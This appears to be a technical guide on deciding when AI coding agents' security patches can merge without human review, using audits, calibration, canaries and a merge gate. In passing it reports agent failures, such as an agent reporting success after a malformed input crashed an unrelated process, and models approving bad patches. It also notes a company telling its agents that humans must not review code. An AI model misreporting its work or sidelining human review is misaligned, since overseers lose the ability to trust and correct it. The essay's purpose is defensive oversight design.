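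The sanitizer bugs are closest to a security team's situation, because each came with a test that reproduces the fault. Half the patches that passed this test were right, and the strictest validation setting raised that share to 62%. For null pointer exceptions, the same setting raised the share of right patches from 38% to 62%. Validation didn't help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination. The researchers suspect that the model accepts patches that add a lock, even if the lock blocks other work for too long.

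In one case, a bug report asked for amounts to appear without decimals when a customer chose to spend points. The agent removed the decimals everywhere. The specification also left out that condition, so the validation filter accepted the patch even at its strictest setting. The report server's agent made the same kind of mistake when it wrote a test that did not cover the encoded name.

At the strictest combined setting, 47% of surviving patches are wrong, about ten times the limit for the login fix. Newer models will probably do better, as Cambronero and colleagues expect. But on these results, a model's approval is a good reason to move a patch near the front of the review queue, not to merge a high-impact patch without human review.

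### Turning stated confidence into a probability

The score in *Abstain and Validate* depends on the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. This differs from the probability that the patch is right, because a model can approve a bad patch in very predictable wording. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage has a similar problem, since the patches it labels "95%" may not be right 95% of the time.

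Cambronero and colleagues note that their abstention filter can work without accurate probabilities, as long as bugs the agent is more likely to fix get higher scores. The decision rule, however, needs accurate probabilities. If the true error probability is 10% and the agent estimates it at 1%, the rule will underestimate the expected loss tenfold.

To calibrate the agent's confidence, a team replaces the stated figure with the success rate it has observed at that level. The team takes past patches from one class, has people audit them, and groups them by the confidence the agent gave at the time. The numbers below are invented:

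| Stated confidence | Patches audited | Patches that were right | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 89% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 90% to 97% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 98% to 100% | 100 | 92 | 92% |

When this agent reports 99% confidence, the team should set p to 8%, not 1%. That would be low enough to merge the dependency update, whose limit is about 12%, but too high to merge the login fix.

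The team should then check the table against later patches that were not used to build it. With more data, it can replace the groups with a curve, fitted by a standard method such as isotonic regression or Platt scaling. It must recalibrate whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since either can change how often patches with a stated confidence of 99% are right. Each patch class also needs its own table, because if most patches in the top group are dependency updates, the group's 92% success rate is weak evidence about login fixes.

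### Proving a property

A formal proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try, and it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. For the report server, the team might want to prove that the program opens only files inside the permitted folders. An SMT solver, which checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, could look for a file name that passes the server's check but leads outside those folders. For the patch that compared only the start of the path, the solver could return a name that leads to `/srv/reports-old`. If the patch is correct, the solver might prove that no such name exists, or it might run out of time.

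The proof is only as good as its description of the server. If the description leaves out symbolic links, an attacker may escape through one. If it assumes a link stays the same between the check and when the server opens the file, an attacker who changes the link in between may get past the check. The proof also would not show that customers had lost access to the 2019 reports, because the property covers only the files the server must not open.

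Automated patching already uses proof tools, but mostly for diagnosis. Popa and Flynn list SMT solvers among the tools that help CodeMender find the root cause of a flaw. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* mentions theorem provers for the same purpose, but "critique" agents for validating patches.

Making the computer enforce a property often takes less work than proving that the code respects it. Google used CodeMender to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts checks on memory access. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a libwebp flaw that attackers used against iPhones in 2023. The report server's team could similarly run the server under an account that can read only the permitted folders, which would protect the payroll file even if the agent's patch was wrong.

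### When nothing crashes

Even if the report server now passes every check in the table, a customer can still download another customer's report by typing its name, because both customers' reports are in the permitted folder. The flaw doesn't cause a crash that would expose it, as with the web service that shows customers each other's invoices.

Czarniak sorts security flaws by the kind of oracle they need. A binary oracle gives an objective result, such as a crash or no crash, and works well for memory corruption. An architectural oracle requires knowledge of what the business intends and which parts of the system should trust one another. He puts authorization bypasses and business logic flaws in this group, along with indirect cases of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Even a crash is not always reliable evidence, since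 a malformed input may bring down an unrelated background process and the agent may then report a success.

Google has so far limited one of its patching services to flaws with a binary oracle. OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, now attaches CodeMender patches to some of its reports, but only for memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). The service confirms that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests. Even with this clear oracle, Google's engineers still review the patches themselves during the beta phase.

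A team can make part of an architectural oracle binary by writing down the rule. For example, once someone who knows the business has listed which customers may read which reports, a test can request every report as every customer and compare the results with the list. The team can also use the list for exploit replay and fuzzing.

There is some evidence that it helps to work out which requests to permit before writing a patch. On PatchEval, Shi and colleagues' system made its largest gains over other agents on authorization flaws, and they credit the agent that does this step. All the systems performed about equally on SQL injection, which has a well-known repair. Their system had no advantage on server-side request forgery, probably because the test environment had no network connection, so nobody could observe the forged requests.

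An agent that infers an access rule from flawed code can repeat the flaw. If the report server has never checked who owns a report, an agent could reasonably conclude that every customer is allowed to read every report. The system's owner therefore needs to confirm the rule before the merge gate uses it.

### What a track record can establish

A team that has audited many similar patches can use the results to estimate p, the probability that a patch is bad. If the team found no bad patches, p is probably low but not necessarily zero.

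If each patch has a probability p of being bad, the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true p were any higher, a spotless record would be an event with less than a one-in-20 chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 100 clean patches, the upper bound is therefore about 3%.

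The worked examples need very different amounts of evidence:

| Patch | Break-even p | Clean patches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency update | 12.2% | 23 |
| Login fix | 4.8% | 61 |
| Login fix behind a temporary block | 0.51% | About 580 |

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true error probability is 2%, well below the login fix's limit, it has only a 29% chance of producing 61 clean patches in a row. It would need an error probability of about 1.1% to have an even chance of passing. An agent with one bad patch can still be certified, but the requirement for the login fix rises from 61 patches to about 97. The team should choose the number of audits and permitted failures beforehand. If the team keeps auditing until the result looks good enough, the bound loses its 95% guarantee.

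The calculation also assumes that the audited patches resemble the next one. They have to come from the same class, because sixty dependency updates provide almost no evidence about a login fix. The team should choose them at random from the patches that passed the automated checks. If all sixty apply the same repair to the same library, they are close to a single observation, because one mistake could affect them all.

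The agent must stay the same too, including its model, prompts and tools. A company with two login patches a month would need two and a half years to collect 61 and about 24 years to collect 580, and it will surely have changed models by then. For rare classes, the team can instead audit the current agent's repairs of old vulnerabilities, which produces evidence much sooner but has the same weaknesses as a benchmark built from old bugs.

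Finally, the audit must be able to find the mistakes. For the 23 successful patches in *The History Is the Detector*, the test only showed that the original exploit stopped working with the patch and worked again without it. The results therefore give an upper bound of about 12% on the rate of that kind of failure, not of all mistakes. The report server's first patch would have passed the same test.

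An audit that misses some bad patches still has some value if the team knows what share it misses. If auditors catch 60% of bad patches, they flag a patch with probability 0.6 × p, and the upper bound on p after n clean audits rises from 3/n to about 5/n. The login fix then needs about 103 clean audits instead of 61. The team can measure the auditors' catch rate by planting bad patches, as it can for reviewers.

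## How likely a bad patch is to be caught, before and after merging

Some bad patches will pass every automated check. A human reviewer stops a share r of these before they merge. Of those that merge, the team reverses a share d before they do serious harm. The worked example of the login fix used guesses of 60% for r and 30% for d, but a team can measure both. If 100 bad login patches merged without review, the team would reverse 30 in time and suffer the full loss from the other 70. With review, the reviewer would stop 60 and the team would reverse 12 of the remaining 40, leaving 28 that cause the full loss.

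### What reviewers catch

In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) tested how well people judge machine-made fixes. They used 34 patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. The patches came from repair tools older than today's coding agents, and all had passed the available tests. Experts had sorted them into three groups: correct, partially correct (the patch closes the vulnerability but may break something else) and wrong.

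The participants were 72 master's students in computer science in Amsterdam. They had 90 minutes of training in spotting vulnerabilities, and 58% had never done it before. In a three-hour session, they labelled every patch and chose one to adopt for each vulnerability. The figures in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of their labels.

| Experts' judgement | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
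|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |

(A chart caption in the paper puts the share of wrong patches that students called wrong at 43%, which doesn't match the counts.)

Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review is an effective but wasteful way to filter out bad patches. If a team merged only the patches that a student called correct, it would reject 91% of the bad ones, counting partially correct patches as bad, but also 78% of the good ones. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad patch, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false rejections.

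If 20% of patches were bad before review, about 9% of those that a student called correct would still be bad, so the students' approval only roughly halved the error probability. The students also had to adopt a patch for each vulnerability, even if they disliked all of them. When at least one correct patch was available, they chose a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice.

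False rejections also lengthen the wait. If a reviewer sends back half of good login fixes, and each round takes two days, a good fix waits four days on average. The delay cost then rises from $100,000 to $200,000. The decision rule can account for this in T, the number of days the vulnerability stays open.

Professional reviewers who know the code should do better than students seeing it for the first time. But they may also do worse than the experiment suggests, because the students had up to three hours for seven vulnerabilities and no other work waiting. Papotti and colleagues summarise an earlier online experiment with 150 developers, in which asking people to review from a security perspective made them more likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve results further.

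### Review under load

Even at 20 minutes each, 2,000 pull requests take about 667 hours to review. Five engineers who each spend two hours a day on review would need 67 working days. To clear the queue in one working week, they could spend only 90 seconds on each pull request.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how one company handled this kind of pressure. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

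| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had examined the extra changes as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have commented on more pull requests. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, though, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to criticise.

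This change could reduce r even for patches that a person still approves. Suppose a review with comments catches 60% of bad patches and a silent approval catches 10%. Then r would fall from about 32% at the company's earlier mix of the two to about 25% at the later mix. These catch rates are invented because He and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers missed.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research repositories. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell for both kinds of change. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but larger changes could also explain the drop. The software-analytics vendor Faros AI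 found that teams with high AI adoption had pull requests 154% larger and review times 91% longer, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps of companies, one that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

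A team with limited time can review a few patches carefully or all of them quickly. In the example above, the five engineers have 50 hours a week, enough for 150 reviews of 20 minutes or 2,000 of 90 seconds. Suppose the longer reviews catch 60% of bad patches and the shorter ones 10%. If the 150 patches account for more than a sixth of the total expected loss, reviewing only those prevents more harm. If every patch carried the same risk, they would account for only 7.5% of the loss, and reviewing all 2,000 quickly would be better. Whether to review selectively therefore depends on how well the team can tell which patches are dangerous.

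### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should raise doubts. Papotti and colleagues looked for a related effect in the second part of their experiment. They truthfully told half the students which tool specialised in security, and told the other half that a general-purpose tool was the specialist. The students could then change the patches they had adopted.

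In both groups, more students adopted the patches with the security label, whether or not those patches were correct. Students who had received the true information switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times, and from one wrong patch to another 36 times. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute the switches to authority bias, though they could not establish whether the false label was as persuasive as the true one.

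A pull request marked "verified by the security agent" could affect a reviewer in the same way. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers behind the 1Password study, warns that people may fall into "cognitive surrender" if they don't read model-written code carefully (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*). Veracode's Tim Jarret considers it premature to let agents merge freely, but he told CyberScoop that 90% of the time the human check might consist of asking whether an automated cross-check approved the patch (*More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*).

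A person who only reads the cross-check's verdict will miss every bad patch that the cross-check wrongly passes. The error probability p already reflects the automated checks, so this reviewer's r is close to zero, and the decision rule favours merging without review. If the patch is too dangerous to merge without review, it needs a reviewer who examines it independently.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

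According to 1Password, confirming that a patch closes a vulnerability and preserves the program's intended behaviour is "itself a nontrivial task". A stronger claim is that checking a complex patch can take as much understanding as writing one.

The stronger claim is plausible when the reviewer has to approve the patch. If attackers can reach a flaw by three routes and the patch closes two, the code may look sound. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to know about the third route, which the author also needed to know about. SRLabs, a security consultancy, adds that AI-written code often lacks an explanation of its purpose from a person who takes responsibility for it. A reviewer may have to work out what the change is meant to do before judging whether it does it.

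Rejecting a bad patch can take much less understanding, because a reviewer with one working attack doesn't need to trace every route. If all the attacks fail, though, the reviewer still has to decide whether anyone has tried the right ones. Anthropic's feedback to 1Password was that verification should rest on running the code rather than reading it, with experts in the relevant field as the final reviewers for now.

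For an expensive system, the reviewer's wages are a minor part of this cost. If a proper check of the login fix took three times as much work, C would rise from $800 to $2,400, but the break-even error probability would rise only from 4.8% to 4.9%. If the extra work doubled the wait from two days to four, the break-even would rise to about 9.6%. A team that needs a deep review should therefore find someone who already knows the code and can start at once, even if that person charges more.

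### Staged release and automatic rollback

After a merge, a staged release limits the damage from a bad patch. The first stage is often a canary release, which sends perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version. Monitoring software compares the two versions on measures such as crashes, response times and successful logins. If a measure crosses a set limit, automatic rollback returns the traffic to the old version.

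The same idea applies to patches for employees' computers and other machines. SC Media's *From change prevention to continuous improvement*, an article that promotes the vendor Tanium, describes "rings", or groups of machines that receive a patch in turn. The first ring should contain the same variety of machines as the whole company. Software records how the machines perform before and after the patch. If something gets worse, the rollout pauses so that a person can decide what to do.

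#### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose a fault affects a share q of requests, and the canary handles n requests. The chance that the fault appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the fault affects one request in 10,000, it has about a 99% chance of appearing in 50,000 requests but only a 39% chance of appearing in 5,000. For a 95% chance, the canary needs to handle about 3/q requests, where q is the fraction of requests affected. That is 30,000 requests here.

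A fault can appear without anyone noticing. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails for reasons unrelated to the patch, and the patch causes one more failure in every 10,000 requests. In 50,000 requests, the old version would produce about 50 failures and the new one about 55. Chance alone often moves the total by about seven, so the difference would not stand out. The canary would need about 900,000 requests for the extra failures, by then about 90, to reach three times the normal variation. An alarm for error messages that the old version never produced could detect the same fault much sooner, possibly on its first appearance.

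The formula also assumes that the fault is equally likely to affect any request. If it affects only month-end invoices, a canary that runs in the middle of the month will miss it, however many requests it handles. The team can add artificial requests for rare but important operations, or keep the old version ready until those operations have run.

A longer canary leaves the vulnerability open longer. If the payments system handles 500,000 requests a day, a 1% canary takes ten days to reach 50,000 requests, while a 10% canary takes one. An attacker who can keep sending requests will soon reach a server still running the old version, so the exposure during a canary is almost as great as before the patch. At the worked example's 1% daily chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is about $500,000 for the ten-day canary and $50,000 for the one-day canary. An urgent security fix therefore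 needs a larger first stage than an ordinary feature.

For faults that monitoring can detect, the team can estimate d by multiplying the chances that the fault appears during the canary, that an alarm detects it, and that the rollback finishes before serious harm. If the last two are 90% and 95%, d is about 85% for a canary of 50,000 requests and 34% for one of 5,000. Rollback also restores the vulnerability, so the same automation should switch on a temporary block if the team has one.

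### Loud and silent failures

A patch that breaks a feature is usually noticed, because requests fail, customers complain, and the monitoring shows a change. If a patch leaves the vulnerability open or adds a new one, legitimate users see nothing wrong. q is then zero for everything the monitoring measures, so more traffic doesn't make the patch more likely to be caught. Even a successful attack may look normal, because when an attacker downloads the payroll file from the report server, the server records a successful request.

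Google automatically detects and reverses patches that make its services worse. To find patches that failed to fix the problem, it has agents check whether each fix works, tests its systems with simulated attacks, and scans the code again with new models. It also repeats scans with the same model, because a second run may find something the first missed. Google doesn't publish how often any of these methods catches a bad patch.

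1Password's results suggest that most bad patches for complex flaws may fail silently. About 73% of the bad patches in its study left a vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. The share of silent failures may be higher, because some of the patches that only changed other behaviour would cause no complaints either.

If d is 90% for loud failures and 10% for silent ones, the average for this mix is about 32%. If pre-merge tests stop 80% of the loud failures and 30% of the silent ones, about 90% of the remaining bad patches are silent, and the average d falls to about 18%.

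#### Estimating d for a hole that stays open

For a silent failure, d is the chance that the team finds the hole before attackers use it. Suppose that on each day the team has a chance g of finding it and attackers have a chance h of exploiting it. If both chances are small and stay constant, the team finds it first with probability:

d ≈ g / (g + h)

If a weekly scan has a 5% chance of finding the hole, g is about 0.7% a day. With h at 1%, as in the login example, d is about 41%. If h rises to 4%, d falls to about 15%. If the team closes the ticket and never looks again, g and d are both zero unless somebody outside the team reports the hole.

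A public patch can raise h by showing attackers where to look. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. These attacks work against machines that have not installed the patch, so the test doesn't measure how easily a model can defeat an incomplete patch. But an attacker who can work out what a patch was meant to fix is well placed to notice a route it missed. Anthropic points out that attackers still have to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

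#### Why the lower figure often governs

An average d is misleading if silent failures also cost more. The table splits the login fix's 20% error probability in roughly the proportions from the 1Password study. It uses assumed costs of $500,000 in lost business for an unnoticed fault in the login page and $5 million for an open security hole.

| | Patch breaks logins | Patch leaves the hole open |
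|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | 5% | 15% |
| Detection probability, d | 90% | 10% |
| Loss if nobody notices in time, L | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss if someone reverses it, l | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $2,725 | $675,075 |

The open hole accounts for more than 99% of the total expected loss of $677,800. A reviewer who catches 60% of both kinds of bad patch would prevent about $407,000 of that loss. Review costs $100,800, so the team should review the patch.

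Suppose the team knows that its rollback system catches 90% of broken releases and applies that figure to every failure. With the original $5 million loss, the formula would give an expected loss of only $100,900. Review would seem to prevent about $60,500, less than it costs, so the team would wrongly merge the patch without review.

The lower figure isn't always decisive. If nobody outside the company can reach an internal service, an open vulnerability may do little harm, and an outage may be the main danger. The dependency update in the worked example is probably closer to this case. When a team cannot separate the two kinds of failure, it should use the lower d for any patch to login, permissions, cryptography or other code that protects something valuable.

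### Measuring both catch rates

#### Planted faults

A team can measure r by inserting known bad patches into the normal review queue. For example, an engineer can take the correct fix for one of the company's past vulnerabilities and remove part of it, so that the patch blocks the original attack but not a close variant. The patches should first pass the usual automated checks, since r applies only to bad patches that reach a reviewer. The merge gate needs a list of these patches so that it can block them even if someone approves them. Reviewers should know that the programme exists but not which patches belong to it.

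If reviewers catch 18 out of 30 planted patches, the estimate of r is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The break-even error probability for the login fix could then be between 3.8% and 6.9%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the interval for r narrows to between 50% and 69%. The team should also record how often reviewers reject good patches in the same queue, and check whether r is lower in busy weeks than in quiet ones.

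Testing with planted faults overstates r if those faults are easier to spot than an agent's real mistakes. Agents' own bad patches, found in later audits, make better tests than faults an engineer invents.

To measure d for loud failures, a team can release a harmless fault to the canary, such as one that makes only artificial test requests fail. The team then records whether an alarm goes off and how long the rollback takes. For silent failures, it can leave known holes in an isolated copy of the system that holds only invented data, but it should never plant a real hole in a live system. If scans and simulated attacks find 3 of 20 such holes within a month, the team can calculate g and compare it with h.

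The team can also use the same planted patches to check whether review and monitoring miss the same mistakes. It runs the reviewer-approved patches in the isolated copy with the usual monitoring and scans. If these checks catch 30% of all planted faults but only 15% of those that reviewers missed, the team should use 15% for patches that people have reviewed.

#### Past incidents and later audits

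The team can test d with less effort by feeding measurements recorded during past incidents through its current alarm rules and checking whether an alarm would have gone off, and how soon. But the company has records only of incidents somebody noticed, so a set of 20 broken releases and one security hole is useful for testing alarms but doesn't show that holes are rare.

Auditing a random sample of merged patches can reveal some of the unnoticed failures. Suppose a team merges 1,000 patches without review, and monitoring exposes 12 bad ones. Auditors examine 100 of the other 988 and find two more. That suggests about 20 bad patches among the 988, so monitoring exposed roughly 12 of 32, and d is about 38%. If the auditors catch only 60% of the bad patches they examine, the estimate of d drops to about 27%.

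Two discoveries are too few to estimate either number precisely. Even with perfect auditors, the 95% interval for d would run from about 15% to 83%. The team can narrow this interval by auditing more patches, concentrating on the classes where a silent failure would do the most harm. It should keep the results for loud and silent failures separate.

#### Reversion records

The reversion rate, which most teams already know, is an incomplete substitute for these measurements. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly while human review declined. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within the next 7 or 14 days. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such measures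 miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

The reversal rate can also fall while the number of reversals grows. In the study's model, reversals per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level by April 2026, but all pull requests had risen to 1.8 times, so the rate fell. Some teams also fix a bad change with another change instead of reversing it, and those fixes may not appear in the count.

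For security patches, the most serious gap in reversion records is that a patch that leaves a vulnerability open won't be reversed for that reason until someone finds the vulnerability. That may happen months after a 14-day window has closed, or only after an attack. A team can use reversion records to check its estimate of d for obvious failures, but it needs audits and deliberately planted vulnerabilities to check it for silent ones.

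## Building the merge gate and widening it step by step

A team applies its estimates of impact, error and detection through the merge gate, which it can build in nine steps:

1. Define the patch classes.
2. Set an impact level for each class.
3. List the evidence that a patch in each class must show.
4. Assign each class to a tier: automatic merge, merge with later audit, one reviewer, or a reviewer plus the code owner (the person responsible for that part of the code).
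5. Write the rule as code.
6. Run it in shadow mode, in which the gate records a decision on every patch but people still review them all.
7. Compare the gate's decisions with the reviewers'.
8. Open one class to merging without review.
9. Audit a random sample of the merged patches, then widen the gate's permission or withdraw it.

### Sorting patches into tiers

A class of fixes should be narrow enough that past patches are good evidence about the next one. "Security fixes" is too broad, because agents find some fixes much harder than others. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler writes that agents are often good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines but struggle with complex ones. He notes that the best agent on PatchBench solved 59% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any agent. A class definition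 should therefore cover the type of flaw, the standard repair, how many places the repair touches and which systems it affects.

The gate must also be able to recognise a class from facts such as file paths and version numbers. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes an agent that merges updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping libraries current. Dependabot was configured differently in each of the company's repositories, so engineers first gave them a common configuration. Updates then arrived with predictable groups and titles, which made them easy to sort automatically.

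The tiers below are an example for a mid-sized company.

| Tier | Typical patches | Evidence the gate requires | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic merge | Minor dependency updates in internal services | The release is old enough, the tests would catch a break and they pass, the team has rehearsed a revert, and the upper bound on p is below the break-even | Audit a random 10% |
| Merge with later audit | One-function fixes with a standard repair in low-impact tools | The same tests, revert and bound; the exploit works without the patch and fails with it; variant attacks fail; old and new versions agree on recorded requests | Read every patch within five working days |
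| One reviewer | Major dependency updates, invoicing code, any class with too few audits | The build and tests pass, and the gate lists any missing evidence for the reviewer | Approve before the merge |
| Reviewer plus code owner | Login, permissions, cryptography and payments; the gate itself; systems with expired inventory records | Everything required for merge with later audit except the bound, plus tests of the written access rules | Both approve before the merge |

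Merging first and reading every patch later takes reviewers as much time as ordinary review. It only removes the wait before merging, so it suits classes of fixes where delay is harmful, or a trial period before automatic merging.

A patch that fits no class should go to a reviewer. Vercel, a web-hosting company, chose a different default. Its agent labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The agent flags 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% can merge unread unless a separate rule protects the files they touch. That may be tolerable in a repository full of styling and documentation changes, but not for a gate that handles only security patches.

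### Writing the rule as code

The whole rule can fit on one page:

```
function decide(patch):
    facts = read_facts(patch.commit)     # from the build system, not the agent
    class = match_class(facts)           # "none" if no class fits

    if facts.release_age < facts.required_age:    return WAIT

    checks = run_checks(patch.commit)
    if checks.any_failed:                         return BLOCK

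    if facts.impact == SEVERE
       or facts.edits_gate_tests_or_permissions
       or facts.inventory_record_expired:         return REVIEWER_AND_OWNER

    if class == none
       or checks.any_missing_or_inconclusive
       or not facts.revert_rehearsed
       or class.p_upper_bound >= class.p_break_even
       or merged_today(class) >= class.daily_cap
       or stop_switch_on:                         return ONE_REVIEWER

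    return class.tier                    # either of the top two tiers,

# or ONE_REVIEWER
```

The break-even comes from the decision rule, and the upper bound on p comes from the class's audits. The gate checks release age only for dependency updates, and does so before running any tests, because installing a poisoned package can be enough to let an attacker in. The stop switch sends patches to people instead of blocking them, so the team can turn off automatic merging without holding up an urgent fix.

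A language model may supply some of the evidence, but ordinary code should make the final comparison. ZenBusiness goes further and runs its fixed rules before the agent starts. Every night, a small program discards updates outside each repository's permitted range, and the agent sees only the rest. The company reasons that "absence of information beats any instruction", since a model can misread a rule but can hardly merge an update it doesn't know about. Some major updates still reach the agent because the company wants its advice on them, but two separate sets of instructions forbid it to merge them.

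### Three patches at the gate

Suppose an agent submits the dependency update and the payments login fix from the earlier examples, along with a fix for an internal tool that staff use to search orders. The tool has an SQL injection flaw because it pastes the search text into a database command. The agent replaces that command with a parameterised query, which passes the text to the database only as data. All three patches pass their checks.

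| | Dependency update | Payments login fix | SQL injection fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact level | Moderate | Severe | Moderate |
| Clean audits in the class | 40 | 5 | 12 |
| Upper bound on p | 7.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Break-even p | 12.2% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Decision | Automatic merge | Reviewer plus code owner | One reviewer |

The new library version came out nine days ago, longer than the required week, and the service's tests exercise the code that uses it. Since p is at most 7.2%, the gate merges the update.

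The gate sends the login fix to a reviewer and the code owner because the fix's impact is severe, without comparing its error probability with the break-even probability. A team could write a gate that made this comparison, but login patches are usually too rare to provide enough audits to estimate the error probability.

For the SQL injection fix, assume that a bad patch would cost $20,000 if nobody noticed it and $200 if someone caught and reversed it. Only 20% of bad patches would be noticed, because the flaw would stay open silently. A review costs $150, takes three days and catches 60% of bad patches. The chance of an attack is 0.02% per day and an attack would cost $20,000, so the expected loss from the delay is only $12. Review is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 1.7%. Agents may be good at this repair, but the team would need 177 clean audits to show that they are good enough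 to skip review.

Reducing the impact may be quicker. If an engineer gives the tool a database account that can read only shipping dates, an attacker gains much less, and both large losses might fall to $4,000. The break-even error probability then rises to about 7.8%, and 37 clean audits are enough.

### Running the gate in shadow mode

Shadow mode produces those audits without extra risk, because people still review every patch before it merges. Reviewers shouldn't see the gate's decision until they have made their own, or the comparison will partly measure how readily they agree with the gate.

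Vercel began this way, with its agent labelling changes silently while engineers corrected its instructions. The agent then posted its labels and reasons on each change, with a link for reporting mistakes. A low-risk label could replace a person's approval only after that. GitLab is at an earlier stage with an AI reviewer that looks for exploitable flaws in proposed changes. GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* tells staff not to merge, block or escalate anything based on the reviewer's findings alone while the company tests whether the reviewer can work without a person.

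A shadow run will rarely produce a spotless record. Suppose the gate and the reviewers judge the same 200 dependency updates:

| | Reviewers approved | Reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gate would merge | 112 | 8 |
| Gate would ask for review | 62 | 18 |

The eight updates that the gate would have merged but the reviewers rejected matter most. Auditors examine them and find that three were bad and five were fine. If reviewers catch 60% of bad updates, they probably missed about two more among the 112 they approved, so p is about 4%. The 95% upper bound is about 11%, just below the limit for this class. The team could open the class, but it would be wise to audit some of the 112 approved updates first, because the margin is small and the 60% is an estimate.

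Reviewers approved 62 updates that the gate would have sent for human review. The gate was not necessarily wrong about these updates, but their number shows how much reviewing the team might avoid if it collected better evidence, for instance by adding tests to the services involved.

### Opening a class and closing it again

The first class to open should have a low impact and a high volume, so that mistakes are cheap and the team soon has enough patches to audit. The team should write down in advance what would make it widen the class or close it. Vercel set three conditions for ending its trial:

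- Engineers reverted more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate.
- The company rolled back more than 7.2 releases a week, also three times the usual rate.
- The team turned against the system.

None of the 671 changes that skipped review was reverted. Phamous and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.6% on the revert rate, but that rate is a poor measure of silent failures.

Vercel's limit on reverts was loose. The revert rate for reviewed low-risk changes was 0.39%, and unreviewed changes could have been reverted 13 times as often without ending the trial. A limit based on the break-even point for the class of change would avoid this problem.

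The size of the audit sample determines how soon the team notices a decline. Suppose the gate merges 200 dependency updates a month and p rises to 15%, which is above the limit. If auditors read 20 updates and catch 60% of the bad ones, they have an 85% chance of finding at least one bad update that month. If they read only five, the chance is 38%.

The team shouldn't automatically close the class after one bad update. Even at an acceptable p of 2%, auditors reading 20 updates a month would find a bad one about every four months. The team can recalculate the upper bound after each discovery and close the class if the bound exceeds the break-even. But it should close the class immediately if a patch has opened a security hole or if the same mistake could be present in other merged patches.

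Widening the gate can mean adding repositories, raising the daily limit or adding a new class. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to trace a problem. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch*, Marcelo Oliveira advises expanding when the process has reduced high-risk exposure without unacceptable regressions, not merely because the agent can produce more changes. When the agent gets a new model, prompt or tool, the class goes back to shadow mode. Czarniak recommends pinning the exact model version so that the supplier can't change the agent without the team knowing.

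ZenBusiness admits that it has no test of whether its agent's judgement is good. It relies on the agent to refuse doubtful updates, since an unnecessary refusal only means that a person reviews the update as before. The company warns that this works only when one kind of mistake does little harm. With a security patch, an unnecessary refusal also leaves a vulnerability open, so a team needs to measure both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

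### What companies already let agents do alone

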